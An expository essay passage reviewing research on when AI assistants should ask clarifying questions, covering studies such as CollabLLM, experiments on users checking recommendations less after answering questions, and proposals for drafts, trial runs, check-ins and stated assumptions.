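Developers usually reward a model for how good each reply looks by itself, which favours giving a full answer over asking a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded replies for how the conversation went afterwards. For each possible reply, it simulated the messages that would follow and scored the conversation for success, length and engagement.

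They had 201 people write something, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with one of three assistants: the trained model, the same model without this training, or the untrained model with an instruction to ask questions. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People also finished 10.4% faster with it than with the ordinary model and 15.6% faster than with the one told to ask. We can use these figures to compare the other two:

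(1 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.156) ≈ 1.06

Simply telling a model to ask questions made people about 6% slower. One person complained that the model "asked me the same questions over and over".

Training also has drawbacks. In a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of questions that were already clear, compared with GPT-4o's 4%.

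M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model by hiding details of an image description and rewarding it for recovering them. With simulated users who answered every question, the model recovered 78% of the hidden details, up from 28% before training. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask questions (14% against 15%), so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

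The benefit carried over to real people. In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate pictures by writing a request and then answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, their images came significantly closer to the originals, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time.

### Feeling understood and checking less

Answering an assistant's questions can make people less careful with what it produces. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. Half the participants received the assistant's recommendation right away, while the others first answered two questions about their preferences.

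Everyone saw three recommendations, and the researchers planted a mistake in two of them. For instance, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a lock herself, then recommend one that she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, when she needed it within one week.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
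| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Average time spent reviewing it (seconds) | 81 | 55 |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, without making them much better or worse at telling correct ones from faulty ones. People accepted correct recommendations more often than faulty ones by 24 percentage points with the questions and 22 points without them.

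Some of the extra acceptance was sensible, because the assistant used people's answers to suit their tastes, while people who weren't asked got a preference chosen at random. But a lock that suits someone's taste can still have a mistake, such as arriving late. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a mistake in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this came from being asked or from seeing their own preference in the recommendation. Participants also didn't have to use or pay for the lock, and people might check more carefully when they are spending their own money.

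### Drafts for people who can't answer yet

Participants in the picture study could answer questions easily because the picture they wanted was in front of them. But someone who wants a poster for a school play may not know what style to ask for until she sees one she dislikes.

For such cases, Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI produce a rough draft before it starts the full job. For a literature review, this could be a list of themes or a single finished paragraph, with comments where the AI is unsure. The user then only has to recognise what she wants. In their study of how professionals brief an AI, they also propose trial runs and planned check-ins, but they did not test any of the three proposals.

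Older research on crowdsourcing, where people hire strangers online for small tasks, offers some support for drafts. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Dow and colleagues, who found that people often improved their instructions only after workers had returned the wrong thing.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the idea with AI. They trained models to offer options while a user's wishes were vague and to settle on one version as they became clearer. In their example, someone asks for an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, she realises she wants something personal but restrained. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, those using the trained assistant were more satisfied and finished faster.

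The method also improved performance by more than 10% with simulated users, but this is weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues programmed those users so that they could not answer an open question such as "what type of pet?" until they had seen a suitable option. An assistant that offered options was therefore bound to have an advantage over one that asked open questions.

Drafts can also shape what people want. The simulated users could discover only preferences they already had, but a real person who sees three posters may settle for the best of them and never think of a fourth. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their own early attempts, so a user who rejects a draft may find the same mistakes in the next one.

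### Trial runs and check-ins

In a trial run, the AI would complete a small version of the whole project. Before reviewing hundreds of papers, it might collect a handful, group them into themes and write an outline. The user might then discover that the AI can't open an important library of papers, or that it skips the themes, and correct the instructions before the AI spends hours on the full job.

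A trial run is better at exposing common problems than rare ones. If one paper in 20 would cause trouble, the chance that a trial with five papers includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

so about three trials in four would look fine. The user also has to wait for the trial and read the result, which is hardly worthwhile for a short task.

Petridis and colleagues suggest that the user and the AI agree beforehand when the AI should stop to check in. It might stop at milestones, such as a finished outline, or when it finds a doubtful case, such as a relevant paper not yet published in a journal. While waiting for a decision, it could prepare one version of the review with the paper and one without, so the user can compare them.

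*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that an agent can do other work while it waits for an answer, but that the person may have several tasks to help with. It also cites Gulati and colleagues, who found that the value of a clarification depends on what is missing and how far the work has progressed. Neither point shows that the check-ins Petridis and colleagues propose would improve the work.

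If the AI decides when to stop, it may miss the point in a task when it should ask, as Pochampally's tests suggest. A fixed schedule, such as a daily report, doesn't depend on the AI noticing a problem. But if the AI deletes the wrong folder at noon, a report at six is too late, so it needs a separate rule for stopping before permanent actions.

### Learning from earlier choices

An assistant that remembers a user's choices can avoid asking many questions. In one of Dong's tests, a model saw which flights somebody had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three flights they would choose next. It could ask a question first. Suppose our traveller's history raises the estimated chance that he hates early starts from 30% to 98%. The assistant can then book the 10 a.m. flight without asking, because the expected loss is 0.02 × £25, or 50p, and a question costs £1.

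This takes no effort from the traveller, but it can hide the assumption from him. Perhaps he avoided early flights because he had to take his daughter to school, and she is now on her summer holiday. A question would have given him a chance to mention this. If the assistant books the later flight without asking, he may never learn that there was a cheaper one.

An agent's memory can also contain preferences that the user never expressed. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a memory of what the user had said and had them check each proposed question against it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%, with little loss in performance. But in the shopping tasks, the agents sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for things the user wanted, and so didn't ask about them. Requiring the agents to give a specific reason for each skipped question fixed much of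 this.

Their design keeps a record that separates the user's own words from what the agent has found or summarised. A product could show people this record, with "prefers late flights" beside the bookings that suggested it, and let them correct it. These tests used simulated users, so they can't show whether real people would look at such a record or spot its errors.

People can also teach a system by choosing between its results. M R and colleagues describe APPO, an image tool that improves a prompt by learning which pictures the user prefers. They acknowledge that it struggles when the original request leaves out something essential, such as the main object. If none of the pictures contains a dog, the tool can't learn from the user's choices that they want one. Edits might be more informative, because a user who adds a dog shows exactly what was missing, but none of these systems learns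 from edits to its finished work.

### Listing what the request leaves out

A tool can also compare a prompt with a list of things people commonly want. Yang and colleagues built two such programs for developers. One, mentioned earlier, chooses which requirements are worth stating. The other rewrites the prompt, tests each version on sample requests, and counts how many requirements the answers meet, including any the prompt doesn't state.

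When prompts started with 19 requirements, the rewriting program raised the share of requirements that Llama 3.3 met by 5.8 percentage points, and the average gain for the two new programs was 4.8 points. Two existing tools that didn't use the list gave no consistent improvement. Both new programs improved product descriptions by about 8 points or more, but neither improved travel advice by even one point.

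These programs are also impractical for someone planning one holiday. Each could try nine versions of a prompt on 30 sample requests. Checking every answer against 20 requirements would take

9 × 30 × 20 = 5,400 checks

for a single prompt. Somebody also has to supply the list and a way of checking each item. A developer with thousands of users may find this worthwhile, and the users needn't do anything.

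A simpler tool could show the list to the user. Before planning a trip to China, it might point out that her request doesn't mention visas, the weather or how much walking she can manage, and let her tick what matters. She would only have to recognise her requirements, but reading a list of 20 could take longer than writing the request. Yang and colleagues didn't test their programs with users, so their results don't show whether people would find such a list helpful.

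The assistant could instead state its assumptions alongside the answer, as in "I assumed that you don't mind leaving at 5 a.m." Zheng and colleagues propose marking which parts of a recommendation reflect the user's answers, which parts rest on assumptions, and which requirements the assistant has checked. They haven't tested this, and they warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people check it even less.

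An assistant can state an assumption and keep working, whereas a question makes it wait for an answer. But the assumption helps only if the user reads it while she can still change the result, so an assistant booking a flight should show it before paying. Stating assumptions might also make some people more honest, since approving "I will report a six for every roll" is harder to excuse than turning a dial towards profit.

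### What people learn along the way

A good question could teach someone what to include next time. One person who used CollabLLM praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". She might mention those things in her next request, to an AI or to a human colleague. She could learn this about writing without changing her mind about what the AI wants or how it fills gaps.

There is little evidence on whether people who are asked a question learn to make their next request fuller. Wu and colleagues followed each person through a single document, and Zheng and colleagues wrote everyone's first request for them, so neither study could show whether they do.

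The effect on beliefs about the assistant is also unclear. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, general trust did not differ significantly between people who had answered questions and people who hadn't. But those who had answered them felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, so they may have concluded, about that one task, that since the assistant had asked about the installation, it must have taken care of it. That conclusion was wrong for the lock that arrived a week late, and the question had encouraged it.

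An assistant that fills gaps by asking may also teach people to say less, just as one that guesses correctly does. Stating a requirement is worth the effort when

p × L > k

where p is the chance that the assistant will neither ask about it nor guess it correctly, L is the loss if it gets it wrong and k is the effort of stating it. If an early flight would cost a woman £40 and mentioning departure times costs her £1 of effort, she should mention them whenever p is above 2.5%. With an assistant that misses only 1% of the time, she can reasonably stop.

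Her habit becomes expensive if she switches to an assistant that fails to ask half the time, because leaving out the departure time then carries an expected loss of £20. The coding agents tested by Ji and colleagues differed this much in how often they asked. A limit on questions could cause the same problem within one product. If an assistant may ask only three questions, a user who has learned to wait for them may never mention a fourth requirement.

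Petridis and colleagues expect people to write looser briefs as good drafts and successful trial runs build their trust, until they give an AI the freedom they now give a colleague. This is also a guess, and nobody appears to have followed people long enough to test it. If it is right, people could save a lot of effort by leaving out details an AI handles every day. But they could also stop mentioning rare ones, such as a visa, which a good draft and a short trial run may never reveal.
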